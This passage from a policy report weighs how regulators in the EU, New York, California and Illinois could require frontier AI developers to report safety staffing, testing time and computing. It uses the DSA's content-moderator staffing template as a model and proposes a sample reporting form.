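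The instructions require full-time equivalents for the staff total but don't repeat this for the language rows. They also leave open whether a platform should count its staff on the last day of the six months or take an average. A company that hired 500 moderators in December could report very different numbers under the two methods. The instructions also don't explain how to divide a moderator's time between two services of the same company, although each service needs its own report.

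The template partly makes up for these gaps by requiring platforms to explain in words how they calculated their staffing. Other text fields cover qualifications, training and support. Platforms must publish the tables in a machine-readable format and keep every version public for at least five years. If they correct a report, they must mark the changes and give reasons. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) records that the company published its first standard report on 27 February 2026 and a second version on 1 April. A researcher who downloaded the report in March would need to check whether any figures had changed.

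### TikTok's moderators

TikTok's figures show how a new counting rule can make a trend harder to interpret. The first two figures in the table come from Euronews (2024), the third from Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, and the last from Social Media Today. The figure for late 2025 follows from Social Media Today's statement that TikTok added 64 moderators in the next half-year.

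| Period | TikTok's EU moderators | Counting rules |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2023 | 6,287 | Before the template |
| January to June 2024 | 6,354 | Before the template |
| December 2024 | 5,807 | Before the template |
| July to December 2025 | 3,674 | Template |
| January to June 2026 | 3,738 | Template |

TikTok's reported number of moderators fell 41%, from 6,354 to 3,738, and Social Media Today concludes that the company has significantly reduced its moderation workforce. But most of the fall came between December 2024 and the second half of 2025, when the counting rules changed. If TikTok had previously counted each part-time moderator as one person, switching to full-time equivalents would have lowered the figure without anyone leaving. TikTok may well have cut thousands of jobs, but these totals don't distinguish job cuts from a change in method. The later rise of 64 is easier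 to interpret because both periods used the same template.

The template's language figures show how many moderators can read each language, not how much of their time they spend on it. TikTok reported eight moderators for Croatian, for example, but they also handled Serbian posts, which the template would not reveal. In the first half of 2024, TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish. It still claimed to cover at least one official language of every EU country, which can be true because English is an official language of Malta and Ireland.

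### How the Commission and researchers used the figures

The clearest case of a regulator using staffing figures came before the template existed. In March 2024, X reported that its moderation team had shrunk by almost 20% since its previous report and that it covered seven official EU languages, down from 11. On 8 May, the Commission asked X for detailed information and internal documents on its moderation resources, according to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024). X had nine days to answer that part of the request, and the Commission could fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

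X's first report was among the hardest to compare with other companies' reports, but the Commission could still compare its 2023 figure with X's figure for 2024. The 2023 figure covered a worldwide team, so if X counted in the same way in 2024, the fall did not show how many of the lost moderators had worked on EU content. Internal documents could show this.

The request was part of an investigation that the Commission had opened in December 2023, not a finding that X had too few moderators. The DSA sets no minimum, so a smaller team is not in itself a violation. The Commission would also have to show, for example, that the remaining resources were no longer adequate for managing X's risks. The published figures gave officials a specific reason to ask, which they would not have had if X had only described its team as "adequate".

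*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) found that DSA data was inconsistent, lacked detail and had no standard reporting structures, which made it harder to compare platforms. The paper covers the Act's transparency tools as a whole, not just staffing, and was written before any platform had published a report under the template.

The template should make the reports' structure more consistent, but it can't ensure that the numbers are right. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) gives the volume of moderation decisions in areas such as scams, rather than the number of moderators, as its example of what will be easier to compare. Researchers can check reported decisions against a public database where platforms record the reasons for each one. There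 is no similar source for checking staffing figures, so outsiders depend more on the independent audits that very large platforms must undergo at least once a year.

### What carries over to frontier AI developers

Many of the counting rules would work for AI developers with little change. Developers also use a mix of employees, part-time staff and outside testers, so readers would need full-time equivalents and a separate figure for contractors. Fixed half-year periods would avoid the irregular timing of reports tied to model releases. A written explanation of the method would help because the first definitions are likely to leave gaps.

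The EU required the figures first and standardised them later, after seeing how companies had interpreted the duty. The early reports were a poor basis for ranking platforms, but they were good enough to prompt questions about X. Regulators of frontier AI could also learn from imperfect first reports, but only if they had the power to require them. None of the AI laws and codes contains an explicit duty like Article 42(2).

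The definition of the work is harder to transfer to AI developers. A moderator decides whether a post breaks a rule, and the job is recognisably the same at TikTok and Meta. Safety research has much less clear limits, and some of it also improves the product, so two AI developers could reasonably count the same job differently.

The number of users also gives a crude but convenient measure of a platform's moderation workload. TikTok had 189 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2026, or about one moderator for every 50,600 users. The number of users would be a poor guide to how many safety staff an AI developer needs, because a model that only the developer's own employees use can still cause severe harm.

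Breaking the DSA figures down by language has two further advantages. First, the 24 official languages form an agreed list, so a report of zero moderators for Maltese shows a specific gap. The Code's four named risks are the nearest equivalent for frontier AI, but much safety research doesn't fit neatly under any one of them. Second, the B2 language level is an existing test of whether a moderator can do part of the job, whereas the Code's qualifications for evaluators are only indicative.

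Automation makes headcount a weaker measure of effort in both content moderation and AI testing. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. The instructions for the staffing table don't define "moderator", and the count may leave out the engineers who maintain the automated systems. A platform could therefore employ fewer moderators while spending more on moderation. The table also has no row for money or computing power, so a version for AI developers would miss much of the effort of a developer that automates its tests.

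## Whether these instruments could carry a standard report of safety effort

Of the instruments covered so far, only the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies to report staffing in a common form. The table compares it with the AI laws, codes and standards. The first five rows are the kinds of provision a legislator can use, and the other six are the points an effort report has to settle. "Part" means an instrument covers only some of the subject, covers it indirectly or makes it optional. "Seoul" means the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

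| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | Seoul | OECD form | ISO 42001 | White House accord | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names who is responsible | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requires adequate resources | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Part | Yes |
| Gives a benchmark input | Part | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Requires a description in words | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | No | Yes |
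| Requires figures | No | No | No | No | No | Part | No | No | Yes |
| Settles who reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Yes |
| Defines which work counts | Part | Part | No | Part | No | No | No | No | Part |
| Fixes a unit | No | No | No | No | No | Part | No | No | Yes |
| Fixes a period | Part | Part | Part | Part | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sets a form and a recipient | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | Yes | No | Part | Yes |
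| Has someone check | Part | No | No | Yes | No | No | Part | Part | Yes |

No AI instrument requires a developer to report a figure for its safety staff, safety spending or safety computing. The OECD's optional estimate of staff time comes closest. Most of the other parts of an effort report exist, but they are spread across different instruments. Under the Code, developers describe their evaluation resources to the AI Office but not to the public, while the OECD's public questionnaire is voluntary. Illinois will have auditors from 2028, but it does not require developers to report staffing figures that the auditors could check.

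None of the instruments sets a minimum size for a safety team, but a standard report of safety effort wouldn't need one. It would need a definition of safety work at a frontier developer that is precise enough for someone to count that work, and none of the instruments provides one.

### A New York rule

Of the three states, only New York has an AI law that expressly lets an office consider new reporting requirements. To impose one, the office, DIGIT, would have to adopt a regulation under section 1429 of the RAISE Act. That section more plausibly covers figures closely tied to a developer's framework than a demand for all safety spending, so a realistic rule would be narrow. It might require developers to report the number of full-time-equivalent staff who carry out the assessments promised in their frameworks, at two fixed dates a year.

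New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has some features that would support a standard report of safety effort. The office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, so outsiders would know whose figures to expect. The Attorney General can seek penalties when a developer fails to transmit a compliant document required under the Act, and a staffing report required by regulation would arguably count as one.

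The regulation would also have to specify who can see the figures. The Act lets developers redact trade secrets from documents they publish to comply with section 1421, so a report under section 1429 would need its own redaction rule. If DIGIT kept the individual reports confidential, it could still publish industry totals in its annual report from 2028.

The weakest point is DIGIT's authority to issue the regulation. A developer could challenge it before the first report was due, and if the court read section 1429 narrowly, DIGIT could only make a recommendation to the legislature.

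### Three options for the AI Office

In the EU, the quickest step would be a template for the part of the Model Report that describes evaluation resources. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the AI Office may issue guidance to clarify concepts in the Code. The office is already developing qualification and independence requirements for external evaluators with outside experts, according to a Commission call for workshop participants. The AI Office could discuss a draft template with the Signatory Taskforce, a group of Signatories that it chairs. The taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with carrying out specific safety and copyright measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

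The Commission has issued a template for model providers before. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority, describes a form for the public summary of training data. The AI Act calls for that template but not for one for Model Reports, which weakens the precedent. A Signatory could ignore a template for evaluation resources and write its own description. The template would also cover only evaluation teams, and companies would report the figures whenever they released or updated a model.

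A revision of the Code could go further and add figures to Measure 8.2, the general rule on resources. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. In one recital, Signatories already recognise that managing systemic risk merits "significant investment of time and resources", so a duty to report the investment would not be a large step in principle. It would still depend on companies' consent, because the AI Office would invite Signatories to sign the updated text and a company may withdraw from the Code at any time.

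Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require, without the provider's consent, documents and any further information needed to demonstrate compliance with Article 53, which covers all general-purpose models, and Article 55, which covers those with systemic risk. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must give its legal basis and purpose, identify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model and then require corrective measures.

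The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably the better date because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers. The Office asked more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data about the missing summaries and about copyright. It sent separate questions on safety and security to developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission did not name these developers at first, but in October cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic.

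According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the safety questions covered protection against theft of the model by people or other AI systems, the access given to external evaluators, the follow-up to those evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release. The list does not include staff or budgets. But evaluators' access belongs to the same passage of the Model Report as staffing and time, so officials have already asked about one part of the resource description.

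The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. Providers of some AI systems may decline to answer a simple request. But according to Mondaq, the rule for model providers is stricter, and they can be fined under Article 101 for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly.

The AI Office could send the same staffing questions each year to every provider of a systemic-risk model, including Meta and others that did not sign the Code. These requests would be most open to challenge on whether the information is "necessary". The AI Office would have a good case for asking about evaluation teams, since an official can hardly judge whether a test was adequate without knowing who ran it and for how long. But a provider asked for its whole safety budget could answer that Article 55 requires it to assess and mitigate risks, not to spend a particular amount.

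Only officials would see the answers, because Article 78 of the Act protects confidential information. The AI Office would also need staff to read them. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* that the Office's safety staff is less than half the size the Code's chairs recommended for the safety unit alone. The figure also shows that an organisation can publish how many of its own staff work on safety.

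### An amendment in California

California's legislature would have to add any reporting duty itself, because SB 53 gives no agency the power to do so. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations only to designate federal rules as equivalent to the state's incident reporting requirements, according to the statute in AGORA. Cities and counties can't add such a duty either, because the Act overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

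Who saw the figures would depend on where legislators put the duty. Figures in the transparency report would be public, subject to redaction. Figures in the summaries of risk from internal use would be reported every quarter but remain confidential.

SB 53 also comes closest of these laws to defining safety staff, in the "covered employees" whom its whistleblower section protects. A developer must tell all of them about their rights, either by posting notices at work or by writing to each of them once a year and making sure that each acknowledges the notice. A company that chooses to write to them already has a list of covered employees, and the legislature could require it to report the number of people on it.

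A company would have a reason not to inflate that number, because each added name would be another employee with special protection for reporting the company. The number would still be crude, because it leaves out contractors and counts someone who spends an afternoon a week on safety the same as a full-time evaluator. An amendment would therefore need to add full-time equivalents.

The obstacle is political, because a staffing report could meet the same opposition that led legislators to remove audits from an earlier version of SB 53. OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to models in training, which suggests that companies can change their positions, but that request does not concern staffing.

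### A criterion for Illinois auditors

Illinois may not need a new reporting duty. The Act requires auditors to examine the "empowerment" of senior personnel, and the agency that administers it could issue guidance that this includes staff, budget and computing power. An auditor who followed the guidance would report how many staff the safety chief had and whether they were enough to carry out the company's own work plan. The public would see a redacted version of the report.

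Auditors could also adopt the criterion without waiting for the agency. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued at a December panel that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit measures, and suggested drawing on bodies such as ISO (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA opposed the Illinois bill, but his point supports the case for a common staffing measure.

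Comparability is the weak point here. Each developer chooses its auditor, and non-binding guidance would let one auditor report full-time equivalents while another wrote that resources "appeared reasonable". Without a prescribed table, nobody could compare the reports the state received, even if each was careful.

### Federal pre-emption

All three state routes are at risk because Congress can override state law. It had not done so by the end of November 2026. The main attempts to override state AI laws had come from the executive branch, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.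 On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides state AI laws that conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority.

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Section 9(b) of the original bill would stop states from creating "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on three subjects, which Broadband Breakfast lists as incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

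On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would turn the clause into "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force and override weaker ones. She had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, which improves the prospects of Trahan's version. However, neither EPIC's director nor a Republican state legislator from Utah, both on the December panel, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

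| State route | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's outline |
|---|---|---|
| New York rule | Probably barred, as a new duty on risk transparency | Survives if it counts as more protective |
| California amendment | Probably barred for the same reason; SB 53 itself gives way to federal law | Survives on the same condition |
| Illinois criterion | In doubt, because the clause names auditing, though guidance on an existing audit may not be a "new" duty | Survives if Illinois's audit is more protective than the federal one |

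Under the outline, much would depend on whether requiring a staffing report makes a law "more protective". A developer could argue that reporting a number protects nobody. A state could answer that the bill itself treats transparency as a safeguard, so requiring more of it is more protective. Without the full text, it is unclear who would decide.

Congress could also require effort reporting. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, and Congress could put staffing and computing figures in the same section. The National Governors Association wants the federal government to oversee risks of national scope and the states to govern how people use AI (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Under that division, effort reporting by frontier developers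 would be a federal task. The European options would go ahead whatever Congress decided.

### A model form

The form below could serve any of the routes. Its half-year periods and full-time equivalents come from the DSA's template. Work counts as safety work if its main purpose is to assess, reduce or monitor a severe risk and the employee's written duties include that work. An engineer who spends 40% of the week on such work counts as 0.4 full-time equivalents.

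| Field | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| 1. Reporter and period | Legal entity, affiliates included, and the half-year |
| 2. Safety staff | Full-time equivalents, as an average and on the last day, split among the Code's four named risks and "other" |
| 3. Outside help | Person-days from contractors and external evaluators, and the amount paid |
| 4. Testing time | For each model released or put into wide internal use: business days of testing and person-days of work |
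| 5. Computing power | Share of research computing that went to safety tests and safety research |
| 6. Company totals | Full-time-equivalent technical staff and spending on AI development |
| 7. Unfinished work | Assessments promised in the framework that the company skipped, shortened or postponed, with reasons |
| 8. Method | How the company counted, which jobs it reclassified, and which executive signs |

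Suppose Larkfield AI, the fictional developer from earlier sections, has 50 full-time evaluators until the end of March and 30 from April. It would enter an average of 40 and a last-day figure of 30. An official comparing the two figures could see that the team had shrunk, which would not be clear from the average alone. If field 7 also listed two postponed tests for loss of control, the official could ask about those first.

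The report would cover only the past half-year and would stay outside the frontier AI framework. This matters because in all three states a staffing figure in a framework can become a binding promise. Larkfield could report 30 evaluators without committing to keep 30.

| Instrument | What it yields today | What the form would add |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Confidential description of evaluation resources for each model, in any unit | Common units, fixed dates, and safety staff outside the evaluation teams |
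| SB 53 | Public description of governance | Public figures on staff and testing time |
| RAISE Act | More detailed description of governance; three contact names | Figures that show whether the governance has people behind it |
| SB 315 | From 2028, an auditor's view of internal controls | Numbers that the auditor can test against payroll |
| Seoul commitments, White House accord | Promises of "sufficient resources" and an empowered team | Evidence of whether companies kept them |
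| OECD form | Free text and an optional, undefined estimate | Definitions, units and a reporting period |
| ISO 42001 | Internal inventory that mixes safety staff with others | A separate count of safety staff |

Under the Code, a standard report of safety effort could show, for example, that two Model Reports that both describe "adequate staffing" refer to 240 and 800 person-days.

### Objections

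The Future of Life Institute has come close to proposing a standard report of safety effort, since its survey asked developers for safety headcounts. Most of the developers that answered the survey left those numbers out. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, sees support for disclosure and third-party auditing among both large developers and safety advocates. That support may not extend to disclosing staffing.

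Critics can fairly object that inputs such as staffing do not show outcomes. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, wants competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", with one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Fathom was arguing for the FRONTIER Act and not against staffing figures, but its reasoning weighs against using them. Similarly, a recital in the European Commission text of the Code credits companies for reaching equal safety by more efficient means, yet a company that did so would look worse on a form that counted people.

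But the outcome here is a catastrophe, and regulators can't wait for several of them to find out which developers were careless. Fathom itself wants the government to have more tools to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A team of three where rivals have 40 is an early sign that could prompt a closer look. Because the figures would be a poor basis for a verdict, a regulator should use them to decide what to ask, as the Commission did with X's moderators.

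Companies could also relabel staff. Larkfield might call its 20 reassigned engineers "safety product engineers" and report no decline. Written duties, the note on reclassified jobs and an executive's signature would make this riskier, particularly in states that punish false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. These measures wouldn't prevent relabeling, and two honest companies could still classify dual-purpose work differently. Changes within one company, counted the same way each time, will be more reliable than small differences between companies.

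The secrecy objection is serious for some fields and weak for others. A rival could use total computing power to guess at training plans, and a zero beside "cyberattacks" might interest someone who wanted to steal a model. The form therefore uses a share of computing power instead of an amount, and a regulator could publish the staff total while keeping the split by risk confidential. A competitor would probably gain less from learning that Larkfield has 30 evaluators. Developers may have to calculate one sensitive total anyway. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, reports that the FRONTIER Act would apply its heaviest duties to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. If so, those companies would need much of the information that field 6 requires.

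A reported number can become a target. If journalists ranked developers by safety headcount, a company could rise in the ranking by hiring 50 junior staff and giving them little to do. Reporting testing time and unfinished work as well would make this harder, because idle recruits would improve neither. Regulators could also decline to publish a score. The pressure could do some good, since a company embarrassed by a very small team might hire people it needs.

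Automation will become a stronger objection as AI systems write and run more of the tests. A developer could then halve its evaluation staff and still test more than before. Reporting computing power would capture some of this testing, but it would not distinguish useless tests from good ones. The staff figure would gradually come to measure how many people are available to check the AI systems' work, rather than how many do the testing. That is still worth knowing, particularly if the model being tested helped to write the test. But a regulator that compared staff figures from 2027 and 2030 without noticing the change would draw the wrong conclusion, so the definitions would need regular revision.

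Cost is a smaller problem. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the group's assumptions. An eight-field form that perhaps five to eight companies file twice a year could account for very little of that sum. The first report would take the most work, because a company that has never counted its safety staff would have to decide which employees qualify.
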